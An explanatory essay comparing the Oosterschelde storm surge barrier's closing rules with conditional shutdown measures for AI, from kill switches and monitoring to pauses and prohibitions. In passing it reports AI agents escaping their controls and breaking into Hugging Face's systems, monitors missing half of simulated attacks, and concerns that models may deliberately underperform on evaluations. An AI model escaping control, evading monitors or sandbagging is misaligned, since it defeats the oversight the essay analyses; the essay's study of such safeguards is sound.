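# Storm Surge Barriers as a Model for Conditional AI Shutdown

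## How the Oosterschelde barrier works, and which AI measures resemble it

The Oosterschelde barrier is a movable flood defence across the mouth of the Oosterschelde, or Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the southwest of the Netherlands. Its gates normally stand open, so the tide runs in and out between its piers. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch water authority, lowers the gates when it expects the sea to rise past a fixed level, which happens about once a year, and keeps them down until the water has dropped again.

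Conditional shutdown measures for artificial intelligence work the same way. An AI system runs by default, and someone stops or limits it when a defined condition arises. AI companies have built a few such measures, most of them very new, and policy researchers have proposed others. Barrier engineers have forty years of practice with theirs. It is uncertain how much of that practice applies to AI, not least because an AI system, unlike a storm, might try to get past the barrier.

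### One closure, 31 January 2022

The sea level at the barrier has two components. One is the tide, the regular rise and fall caused by the moon and sun, which Rijkswaterstaat can compute long in advance. *Oosterschelde 11* (2026), Rijkswaterstaat's tide table for the measuring station of that name, lists a low water of 1.64 m below NAP on the morning of 5 January 2026 and a high water of 2.04 m above NAP six hours later. NAP (Normaal Amsterdams Peil) is the Dutch reference level for heights, close to the average level of the North Sea. On 11 January, just after the moon's last quarter, the two high waters reach only 1.30 m and 1.21 m above NAP.

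A storm surge is a temporary rise of the sea above this normal tide, caused by wind and low air pressure, so tide tables cannot include it. A 1.5 m surge on the high waters of 11 January would leave the sea below 3 m, while the same surge on the afternoon of 5 January would raise it above 3.5 m. Forecasters therefore have to predict the hour of a surge as well as its height.

*Stormvloedrapport SR99* (Zijderveld, Verboeket and colleagues, 2022), the official record of the storms Malik and Corrie, reports that on Friday 28 January 2022 Dutch forecasters saw a chance of a storm surge in the days ahead. Malik came first and raised the water to 2.54 m above NAP at Roompot Buiten, the gauge used in deciding whether to close the barrier, but the gates stayed open. The warning office kept its staff in place, and at 21:00 on Sunday 30 January it forecast that Corrie would raise the water to 3.10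 m at the next afternoon's high water, with 1.72 m from the tide and about 1.4 m from the surge.

That forecast exceeded two levels that Rijkswaterstaat had set beforehand. The Operations Team goes to its posts when the forecast reaches 2.75 m, the action level, and closes the gates when it reaches 3 m, the closing threshold. The team had 16 hours' notice for Corrie. Rijkswaterstaat adviser Marc Walraven puts the usual notice at 16 to 24 hours in *Precision work on the Eastern Scheldt Barrier* (2025).

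On Monday at 10:25 the team began to lower the gates. A spokesperson expected the last of them to be down around noon, according to NL Times' *Storm Corrie* (2022). That fits the closing time of about 75 minutes given in Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier*, which also explains that an operator in the control centre, on the artificial island of Neeltje Jans, presses a button to lower all 62 gates. Rather than closing as early as it can, the team times the closure so that the water shut inside the estuary stands at about 1 m above NAP. *De effecten van zeespiegelstijging en zandhonger op OS bijlagen* (2019) records this rule.

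High water came at 13:20 and reached 3.24 m, 14 cm above the forecast. The forecast assumed an open barrier, but the gates were closed and the water piled up in front of them. Zijderveld and colleagues estimate that this added about 15 cm, so with the gates open the sea would have reached roughly 3.09 m, almost exactly as forecast.

The operators can raise the gates once the sea has fallen to the level of the water inside, because there is then no net pressure on the gates from outside. *Overview storm surge barriers* (2018), from the Dutch water research institute Deltares, gives this rule for barriers in general.

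Three weeks later, during storm Franklin, the forecast for the early high water of 21 February was 2.80 m, enough to call in the team but not to close the gates. Zijderveld, Verboeket and colleagues (2022) report in *Stormvloedrapport SR100* that squalls then pushed the water up to about 3 m and the team closed the gates. The water peaked at 3.11 m. Without the lower action level, nobody might have been on hand to close them.

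Franklin was nearly a missed closure, a dangerous event during which the gate stays open because nobody judges the threshold to be met. A false closure is one that turns out not to have been needed. In a failure on demand, people decide to close the gate but it does not close. Engineers measure this last risk per demand rather than per year, and the glossary of *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), a Dutch government review of flood defences, defines the reliability of closing this way. The yearly risk therefore depends on how often the barrier has to close. With a failure probability of 1 in 100 per demand, a barrier that closes once a year fails about once a century, and one that closes ten times a year fails about once a decade.

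### The structure and its relatives

The Oosterschelde barrier is a response to the storm surge that broke the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in hundreds of places on the night of 31 January 1953. More than 1,800 people died, and by Deltares' figures the water destroyed 50,000 homes and covered more than 150,000 hectares. The country then built the Delta Works, thirteen dams and barriers that shorten the coastline and close most of the sea's routes inland. The government first planned a solid dam for the Oosterschelde but gave it up to save the tidal estuary and its fishery.

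Construction ran from 1976 to 1986 and cost about €2.4 billion. The barrier is 9 km long, of which 3 km can close; artificial islands and fixed dams make up the rest. The movable part has 65 concrete piers with 62 steel gates between them. The gates span three tidal channels, and the row of piers in each channel has one more pier than it has gates. Each gate is about 42 m wide and 6 to 12 m high, and weighs 260 to 480 tonnes.

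Forecasts reach the barrier's closing threshold of 3 m about once a year. Deltares counted 26 closures from the opening to January 2018. The design level, which the closed barrier has to withstand, is far higher, and the sea should reach it only once in 4,000 years on average. The chance of that happening at least once during the 200 years the barrier was meant to last is about 5%.

Between storms, the staff maintain the machinery and hold trial closures, lowering gates in calm conditions to test equipment and people. After forty years, many parts are wearing out. Rijkswaterstaat's *Mini Eastern Scheldt Barrier withstands extreme storm tests* (2026) describes scale-model tests in preparation for a major renovation.

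Four other barriers differ from this one in ways that matter for AI.

The Maeslant barrier closes the shipping channel to Rotterdam with two curved gates, each 210 m wide. A computer system under human supervision starts the closure based on the forecast, and the standard allows one failure in a hundred closures, according to EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026).

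The Thames barrier has protected London since 1984. It has ten gates, and a human controller decides when to close them. Its designers duplicated and separated its systems to guard against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

The Ramspol barrier, near Kampen in the Netherlands, consists of three tubes that lie on the bed of a waterway until pumps and blowers fill them with water and air. Its control system responds to the measured water level and current direction, and uses no forecast.

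MOSE, at Venice, has 78 hinged flaps across the lagoon's three inlets. The flaps rise from the bottom when operators fill them with air. The threshold for closing is low, at 1.10 m above the local reference level, and Deltares expected three to five closures a year.

A single storm can require several barriers to close. *Waterschappen nemen maatregelen vanwege storm*, a notice from Unie van Waterschappen, the association of Dutch regional water authorities, lists the Oosterschelde, Maeslant and Ramspol barriers among those that Rijkswaterstaat closed within a few hours.

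### What there is to stop in an AI system

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the software that runs them. The developer sets the parameters by training the model, which takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

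There is therefore no single place for a gate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a company can turn off one server, but powerful systems run across many. A model's life also has several stages where a gate could go. Someone who wants to stop "the AI" has at least five things to choose from.

- A training run. The developer halts the computation and can resume later from a saved copy. Models it has already finished are unaffected.
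- Internal use. Developers run new models inside the company, often as agents with access to its own code and computers, before the public sees them. Only the developer can stop this selectively. A temporary halt to training, testing or internal use is a pause.
- Public access. The developer stops answering users' requests, for one model or for all. This is a suspension if it is temporary, and by itself it leaves internal use running.
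- One account, session or agent. The developer cuts off a single customer or task and everyone else carries on. A business that deploys agents can often do the same for its own.
- One capability. The developer withdraws a tool, such as the ability to run code, or filters out answers on a dangerous subject such as the design of viruses.

The developer can reach all five as long as it keeps the parameters to itself. It cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A cloud provider, which rents out the chips, can cut off a customer's machines, stopping a training run or a whole service, but it usually cannot remove one capability and leave the rest. If it also resells access to the model, it can close its own customers' accounts.

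A government normally cannot switch off an AI system itself. It has to order the developer or the cloud provider to do so, which requires a legal power and a company within its jurisdiction. A 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank in Washington, would change this by using AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that whoever issues the licences could withhold computing power. The countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, Axios notes, and existing versions of the mechanism would need stronger protection against tampering.

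The measures already in use are among the narrower ones on the list. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitoring model now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. They must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

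OpenAI's procedure is probably the existing measure most similar to the Oosterschelde barrier, since it includes monitoring, alerting a team and a rule for closing. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is slightly more notice than the 16 to 24 hours the barrier's team gets. However, OpenAI's estimate is a judgement in hindsight about a known case, while the barrier's figure comes from routine operation.

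### Pairing the parts

The comparison is only useful if the parts correspond, and some correspond better than others.

Two AI measures might correspond to the forecast. The first is evaluations, which test what a model can do. Developers use them to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. Evaluations resemble the forecast because they can come before the harm. The second is monitoring agents as they work, which is more like the water gauges that trigger the Ramspol barrier.

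Forecasters have an advantage over both, because every high water shows them how far off they were. Across the Dutch stations, the forecasts for storms Malik and Corrie ranged from 17 cm too high to 33 cm too low. The figures for AI monitoring are weaker. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the attacks every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the result is not a detection rate for ordinary use. It does suggest that many shutdowns would never start, even with a good shutdown mechanism.

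Comparing the estuary to a model's users is also awkward, because the people around the Oosterschelde who put up with the closure are the same people it protects from flooding. When a model is shut down, the users who lose access may be entirely different people from those it endangered.

The pairings below are hypotheses. The last column states what would have to be true for each to hold.

| Barrier | AI system | What would have to be true |
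|---|---|---|
| Storm surge, on top of the normal tide | Hazard: dangerous ability or behaviour, on top of ordinary use | People can tell the hazard from ordinary use, it passes, and it does not adapt to the gate |
| Forecast of the water level | Evaluation of the model, with monitoring as the gauge | The result comes before the harm, on a scale on which someone can fix a threshold |
| Action level of 2.75 m | Alert that calls the responders | The time between alert and harm is longer than the time people need to act |
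| Gates | Stopping mechanism: pause, suspension, blocked account or capability | Closing it stops the hazard, and no other route stays open |
| Estuary, which loses its tide during a closure | Users, who lose the service | They can bear the interruption, so that operators dare to close |

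## Choosing between a permanent closure, a conditional one and none

The Dutch government reconsidered the Oosterschelde dam after construction had begun. It compared the cost and safety of a permanent closure, a conditional one and none at all, and chose a gate, the conditional option. People now argue over the same three choices for AI, but with much less reliable estimates of cost and safety.

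### How the dam became a gate

After the flood of 1953, the Delta plan called for solid dams across the inlets of the southwest. Only the shipping routes to Rotterdam and Antwerp would stay open, with higher dikes. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Design plan Oosterschelde Storm-surge barrier* (1994), the dams were meant to keep out storm surges and to turn the inlets into freshwater lakes, because salt was a growing problem on the islands. The planners knew that this would destroy the local fisheries, and the law provided compensation. They took the loss of the tidal flats for granted.

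By 1971 builders had made three artificial islands in the mouth of the Oosterschelde and were preparing to dam the channels between them by 1978. Protests had begun in the late 1960s. Scientists had realised how many birds feed on the estuary's mud flats and how many North Sea fish grow up in its water. Fishermen and action groups took these findings to Parliament and argued for leaving the inlet open and raising the dikes around it. Farming organisations and water boards wanted the dam, and asked whether people had already forgotten the 1953 flood.

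In 1973 the responsible minister appointed the independent Klaasesz Committee, which recommended a movable barrier. The committee estimated that the barrier would take 10 to 15 years instead of 5 and cost 1.6 billion guilders more than the dam. (A guilder was worth about €0.45 when the euro replaced it.) Parliament accepted a version of this in November 1974, by 75 votes to 67, on three conditions. The barrier had to be technically feasible, it had to be ready in 1985, and the extra cost could not exceed 1.75 billion guilders plus a margin of 20%. If further study showed that the barrier would fail any of these conditions, the country would build the dam.

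Rijkswaterstaat and its advisers, among them the American RAND Corporation, spent the next year and a half on that study. These are some of the results:

| | Solid dam | Movable barrier | Open inlet, higher dikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of full protection | 1980 | 1985 | 1994 |
| Chance of flooding before then | 2.5% | 3.5% | 9% |
| Length of the main defence | 9 km | 9 km | 145 km |
| Yearly loss of fishery work, in man-years | 160 | 7 | 0 |
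| Construction cost, in million guilders | 2,135 | 4,635 | 3,620 |

The barrier was the most expensive choice. It saved nearly all the fishery work but added one percentage point to the risk of a flood during construction. Leaving the inlet open was also expensive, because it required strengthening 145 km of dikes, and it left people exposed to flooding the longest. The study made no recommendation because it treated the choice as political.

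Parliament approved the barrier in June 1976 even though its extra cost, about 2.5 billion guilders, exceeded Parliament's limit of 2.1 billion, including the margin. The approval was conditional on the cost rising no further. In 1980 it became clear that the cost would rise further, and in 1981 it became clear that the barrier would not be operational before 1986. Under the 1974 terms, either problem would have been a reason to go back to the dam. Rijkswaterstaat explains that by then the work was so far along that changing course no longer made sense.

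The compromise also had drawbacks. When closed, the barrier is less watertight than a dam, and the estuary has to absorb what leaks through. When open, it still narrows the estuary's mouth, and the first design would have left only 60% of the tidal range at Yerseke, further inland. In 1977 the government and Parliament chose a wider opening, at an estimated extra cost of 100 million guilders. Farmers lost the most, because most of the islands never got their fresh water.

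### Four conditions for a gate

A dam gives up the whole value of an open inlet for almost complete protection. A gate keeps most of that value, but sometimes it will not be shut when it should be. The trade can be written as an inequality. Let V be the yearly value of staying open and f the share of the year during which the gate is shut. Let n be the number of dangerous events a year, q the chance that the gate is not shut when one arrives, and D the damage that follows. C is the extra yearly cost of a gate compared with a dam. Ignoring the small risk that the dam itself fails, the gate is the better choice when

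V × (1 − f) > n × q × D + C

Four conditions make that likely.

- The danger comes in episodes, which keeps f small. One closure of half a day each year makes f about 0.1%.
- People can see the danger coming. If they cannot, missed closures raise q.
- The gate closes faster than the danger arrives. The Oosterschelde gates need about 75 minutes, and the team usually has at least 16 hours.
- Staying open is worth much. V has to outweigh both the remaining risk and the cost of the gate. Parliament in effect judged a living estuary to be worth 2.5 billion guilders in extra construction.

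A gate can meet all four and still suffer a failure on demand, which also counts towards q.

### Testing the conditions on AI

**Does the danger come in episodes?** A storm surge recedes within hours, whatever people do. Some AI hazards also pass, but only when someone fixes the problem, so nobody can calculate in advance how long a closure will last. For example, when an agent misbehaves, its operator may halt it until engineers find the cause and restart it. If somebody discovers a way around a model's safety filters, the developer may withdraw the affected capability until it has a fix.

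A dangerous capability, such as helping to design a virus, persists once a model has it, and other developers will probably soon have a model that can do the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that better algorithms and data keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve. The danger is more like a permanent rise in sea level than a surge. A gate that closes against it has no natural moment to reopen, so f approaches 1 and the gate loses its advantage over a dam.

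Closing can still help against a persistent hazard if people use the time to strengthen other defences, as the Dutch could have done by raising their dikes. Anthropic did something like this in late 2026. It delayed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it had better filters against misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company also moved technical staff to safety work and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

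Engineers know how to work towards better filters and fewer security holes, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that is, how to get an AI that is far more capable than people to pursue the aims its makers intended. A closure that stays in place until that problem is solved could last decades, so for practical purposes it is permanent, like a dam.

People can sometimes see danger from a misbehaving agent coming, if OpenAI's hindsight estimate for the Hugging Face break-in is right. The evidence is less encouraging for more capable systems. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, warns that models may deliberately underperform on evaluations and that a catastrophe may come without any smaller accident first. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, add that nobody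 knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

Setting up a conditional AI shutdown takes longer than carrying it out. An operator can cut off an agent in seconds once someone has decided to. Scher and colleagues worry most about a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Even that loop would take months or a few years to produce systems far beyond human ability, and a company can halt a training run much sooner. But MIRI expects that the technical and legal means to halt AI development worldwide could take years to set up. The Oosterschelde barrier opened twelve years after Parliament first voted for it, and choosing it meant accepting the flood risk in the meantime.

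Almost everyone in the debate, including those who want a prohibition, thinks staying open is worth a lot. But D, the damage from an event that gets past the gate, may also be enormous. Suppose one dangerous event comes each year, and each one that gets past the gate does damage worth a thousand times the yearly value of staying open. Even if the gate cost nothing and hardly ever closed, q, the chance that it fails to stop an event, would have to be below 1 in 1,000 for a conditional closure to be better than a permanent one. No one can currently show that an AI shutdown measure is that reliable. If D includes human extinction, the requirement is far stricter.

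There is a good case for a conditional closure when the hazard is episodic. When the hazard is persistent, the case depends on whether a repair is expected soon and how bad the worst outcome could be. People who disagree about those two things support quite different measures.

### A lasting prohibition

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prevent the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a little below the scale of several recent models, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about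 $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The dam would stop only new AI capabilities. People could keep using today's AI, so they would give up less than under a ban on all AI.

The best case for a permanent closure is that the worst outcome is irreversible and may come without warning. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Under those assumptions, a gate that usually works is not good enough. The agreement also has to cover every country, just as a dam has to cross every channel. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere,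 might gain a couple of years.

They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the powers needed for enforcement could help authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will does not now exist.

Even with political will, people could still object that waiting is dangerous too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about what is at stake for people already alive, compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient with advanced heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation faces a small risk of death every day, which adds up. If superintelligence could cure diseases, people would die during a long prohibition who could have been saved. The comparison is less persuasive if the operation might also kill everyone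 else, including people not yet born, because the patient's own odds don't measure that risk.

As a fallback, MIRI proposes that governments not ready for a halt first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means that a halt would need. They would have to build it before the danger arises, but could decide later whether to use it. A storm surge barrier has a similar advantage over a dam, because its gates can stay shut for as long as people want but can also open for the tide.

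### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise about what it will do if a model reaches a capability threshold. It is the closest of the four options to the Oosterschelde barrier. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. That November, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a series of such thresholds. According to VandeHei and Allen in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), developers would share limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next limit.

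A conditional commitment is appealing because it imposes few burdens until a model reaches the threshold. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is thirty years away can sign it alongside someone who expects it next year, because the sceptic does not expect those burdens soon.

But a conditional commitment has to be kept when stopping means giving up the most, and the Dutch experience is not reassuring. In 1974 Parliament set a cost limit and a deadline for the barrier, and committed to building the dam instead if either was exceeded. It accepted a cost above the limit in 1976, and when the deadline slipped in 1981, too much concrete was already in place to switch to the dam. Carrying on may well have been the right decision, since the barrier has worked, but it was not what Parliament had committed to do.

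A developer that has just finished training an expensive model is in much the same position as the Dutch in 1981. That suggests doing the check at the start of a training run, before the money is spent, even though less is known about the model then. It also suggests giving the decision to someone who has not paid for the model.

### A routine hold on every new model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wants to slow development instead, and one of his proposals to Congress is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build later ones.

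The hold would pause one kind of internal use of the model without keeping the model from the public. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei calls it "a control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A scheduled hold has the great advantage that nobody has to detect anything to trigger it. A storm barrier run this way would close at fixed times whatever the forecast, so a wrong forecast could not lead to a missed closure. Evaluators would have two or three months to examine each model before it influenced its successors. If they found something alarming, another measure would be needed when the hold ended. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggests giving the government authority to block training or releases.

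The main objection is that a hold on the newest model may not slow AI progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day hold delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day hold by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk. They are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but this explanation seems right.

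Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Amodei says the period may grow, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, is not impressed by this. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the second figure to 85. His objection is about forecasting, since slowing down only postpones the disaster if nobody can tell how close it is. Slowing down makes more sense if evaluators learn something useful during each hold.

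### No special measure

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks that AI developers need no new regime and can agree to slow down if they want to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. He opposes suspending antitrust law for them, which he says would let them "form a cartel", and replacing liability with an approval process. He describes the fear of AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

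The best argument for having no closure is that nobody has to guess a threshold in advance. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to find the dangers itself, and it knows the product better than a regulator would. The European Union is strengthening this incentive. From 9 December 2026, it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence.

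Liability, however, compensates people only after the harm is done. It works for harms that a company can survive and compensate, which includes many episodic ones. It is a weak deterrent against a disaster larger than the company's assets, and no deterrent at all if nobody is left to sue. MIRI similarly objects that light regulation in general does nothing about loss of control over AI. Leaving an inlet open also costs money. The Dutch figures put the necessary dikes at 3.6 billion guilders, and the equivalent for AI is heavy spending on defences such as computer security and protection against engineered viruses. MIRI doubts that such defences would be enough, since biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

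Sacks makes a further argument that applies to any measure the large developers ask for. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that a big company with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

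VandeHei and Allen relay the usual reply from AI safety advocates that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that people can download and modify. That may be a reason to regulate some small models, but it does not answer the objection about cost. A better answer is to confine the rules to frontier models. Amodei's waiting period already has that limit, so a firm adapting a small model for its own customers would not have to wait. Sacks's objection does have merit for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would still face the audits.

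Others share his suspicion of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) also supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, the way to address capture is to have someone other than the companies write the rules. The Dutch did roughly that in the 1970s, when fishermen and farmers both lobbied hard but an independent committee drew up the compromise and Parliament voted on it.

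## Setting the threshold for closing

After choosing a barrier with gates, the Dutch had to decide at what water level to close them. If the threshold is low, the gates close often, and the estuary loses some of the tide that Parliament had paid so much to keep. If it is high, the gates may stay open during a storm that the dikes behind them cannot withstand. AI developers face the same trade-off when they set a capability threshold. They also have to work out what to measure, since nothing in AI corresponds neatly to the height of the sea.

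### Why the barrier closes on a forecast

The action level of 2.75 m and the closing threshold of 3 m both apply to the forecast water level. *Veilig getij* (Vereeke, Verhees and colleagues, 1991), Rijkswaterstaat's evaluation of the barrier's first five years, explains why. A team that acts on a forecast can choose when to close the barrier and so keep the water inside the estuary at the usual 1 m. If the team waited for the sea to reach 3 m, the estuary would already have filled to about the same height, and the dikes around it would have to hold that water back.

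The barrier also has an emergency system that lowers the gates automatically, without using a forecast, when the measured sea level outside passes a set value. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Rol van stormvloedkering voor lange termijn veiligheid en functiebehoud van Oosterschelde* (2012), the gauge is at Roompot Buiten, and the emergency level need not equal the forecast level. The system is there in case the forecast is missing or poor, the team fails to get to its posts, or the sea rises past the emergency level although forecasters expected less. Rijkswaterstaat reports that nobody has ever needed it.

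But it could not replace the forecast. Before the barrier opened, a Rijkswaterstaat project called BARCON (for "barrier control") calculated how safe different closing rules would be. Closing on measurements alone failed the safety standard at every level the engineers considered.

### Where the 3 metres came from

The Delta Commission had based that standard on the once-in-4,000-years design level. The BARCON engineers added a reserve, requiring the chance of flooding in any area around the estuary to stay below 1 in 40,000 a year. This gave them an upper limit of 3.50 m for the closing threshold. They set a lower limit of 2.75 m to protect nature and fisheries.

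In 1986 the minister chose 3.25 m as the eventual threshold. For the first storm season the team closed the barrier at 2.75 m because of construction work, and then at 3 m to gain experience. It never moved to 3.25 m. Municipalities and water boards objected that the water inside the estuary was rising higher than expected, even in storms, and the minister's successors waited for the evaluation. Vereeke and colleagues then repeated the BARCON calculations with five years of measurements and found that any threshold above 3 m failed the standard. More of the tide came through the open gates than the designers had assumed, and storms with several dangerous high waters in a row were much more likely. Closing as seldom as possible best protected the estuary, so they recommended 3 m, the highest safe threshold.

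The threshold for closing is 3 m, well below the level at which the sea would cause an obvious disaster. The dikes could hold back at least 4.30 m at Burghsluis and 5.40 m in the eastern part of the estuary. The threshold is lower because the calculations had to allow for a dike failing without water coming over the top, for example when seepage carries sand away from underneath it.

### The cost-loss rule

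Forecasts in those years were off by about 25 cm (one standard deviation). The worst were 59 cm too high and 34 cm too low. As a precaution, the team based its decisions on the upper edge of the forecast's margin of error. Between October 1986 and June 1991, it took up its posts 18 times and closed the gates for six storms. The gates were closed during eleven high waters, and in five of them the sea stayed below the threshold.

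Those five were false closures. Whether five out of eleven is too many depends on what a closure costs and what it prevents. Let C be the cost of closing once, L the loss that closing would avoid if the dangerous event came, and p the probability that it comes. A team that closes pays C whatever happens. A team that stays open loses L with probability p, or p × L on average. Closing is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, in other words when

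p > C / L

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. In an invented example, the forecast is 2.80 m with a standard error of 0.20 m, and harm begins at 3 m, one standard error above the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of harm is about 16%. Suppose that closing costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, so that C / L is 0.1. Since 0.16 is more than 0.1, the team should close, even though most closures at that forecast would be false.

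With the same cost-loss ratio, the forecast at which the team should close depends on how good the forecasts are:

| Standard error of the forecast | Close when the forecast exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 2.87 m |
| 0.20 m | 2.74 m |
| 0.40 m | 2.49 m |

Better forecasts allow a higher threshold, and so fewer closures. BARCON allowed for forecast error more roughly, by advising that the forecast level be set 0.25 m below the emergency level. The minister made the two equal instead, and Vereeke and colleagues warned that forecasts close to the threshold then need careful handling. If the team keeps the gates open at a forecast of 2.95 m and the water rises slightly higher than predicted, the emergency system will close them when the estuary is already full.

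The simple rule assumes a single decision that nobody can revise. During storm Franklin, when the forecast was also 2.80 m, the team could wait and see because it was already at its posts. Calling in the team costs much less than closing the gates, so the cost-loss rule gives a lower threshold for it. Once the team is in place, it can put off deciding whether to close the gates until it knows more.

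The rule requires an estimate of L. The Dutch avoided estimating it for every storm by setting an acceptable chance of a flood and then minimising closures within that limit. This method may be more practical for AI, because estimates of the worst loss differ widely.

### Too many alarms at Ramspol, one too few in Venice

The Ramspol barrier works with three fixed water levels. Rijkswaterstaat starts the closing procedure at 0.20 m above NAP and stops ships from passing at 0.40 m. At 0.50 m the barrier closes if the water is also flowing inland. Prins (2025), in *Optimisation of the Operation of the Ramspol Barrier*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that under these rules the team often mobilises but the barrier does not close. The barrier closes only once or twice a year. Ships that cannot pass may lose up to a day on the detour.

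Prins also simulated nine situations in a simplified model of the surrounding lakes and rivers. Closing sometimes left the water behind the barrier higher than if the barrier had stayed open, because a closed barrier keeps river water from flowing out. This could happen when the level was already steady or falling. When the lake started above 0.50 m, a little wind was enough to cause an unnecessary closure. A false closure at Ramspol can therefore reduce safety as well as hold up ships, so C includes some flood risk.

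Prins recommends closing only when the inland flow persists and using forecasts 24 to 48 hours ahead to plan the team's work. These results come from a model, and Rijkswaterstaat would have to test them before changing the rule, but they show that a clear threshold can still be a poor guide to danger.

Most of Venice flooded on 8 December 2020 when the new MOSE barrier stayed open. CNN reported that operators raised the barrier during its test phase, which was still under way, only for a forecast above 130 cm, a level at which nearly half the city is under water, and that the final threshold would be 110 cm.

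Reports differ on both the forecast and the actual water level that day. Daily Sabah's *Venice underwater as extreme rain, wind takes city by surprise* (2020) gives a forecast of up to 120 cm, and Water News Europe's *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure* (2020) gives 125 cm. CNN gives a water level of 138 cm, Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* a peak of 144 cm, and Water News Europe 145 cm. Depending on which figures are right, the forecast was 13 to 25 cm too low. Eos puts the error at about 5 cm, but that is more likely the difference between a forecast of 125 cm and the threshold.

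An error of that size is ordinary for a storm forecast, so the procedure should have allowed for it. According to Water News Europe, the gates can rise within 30 minutes, but the authorities had to decide 48 hours ahead, partly because of shipping. ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020) reports that by the time they saw the forecast was wrong, it was too late. We are here Venice's *Venice stricken by floods in great barrier grief* (2020) includes remarks to The Times in which Jane Da Mosto, a campaigner for the city's preservation, asked why the managers had not kept staff on standby. The Dutch action level puts staff on standby. The final threshold of 110 cm would also have helped, since a forecast of 120 or 125 cm exceeds it.

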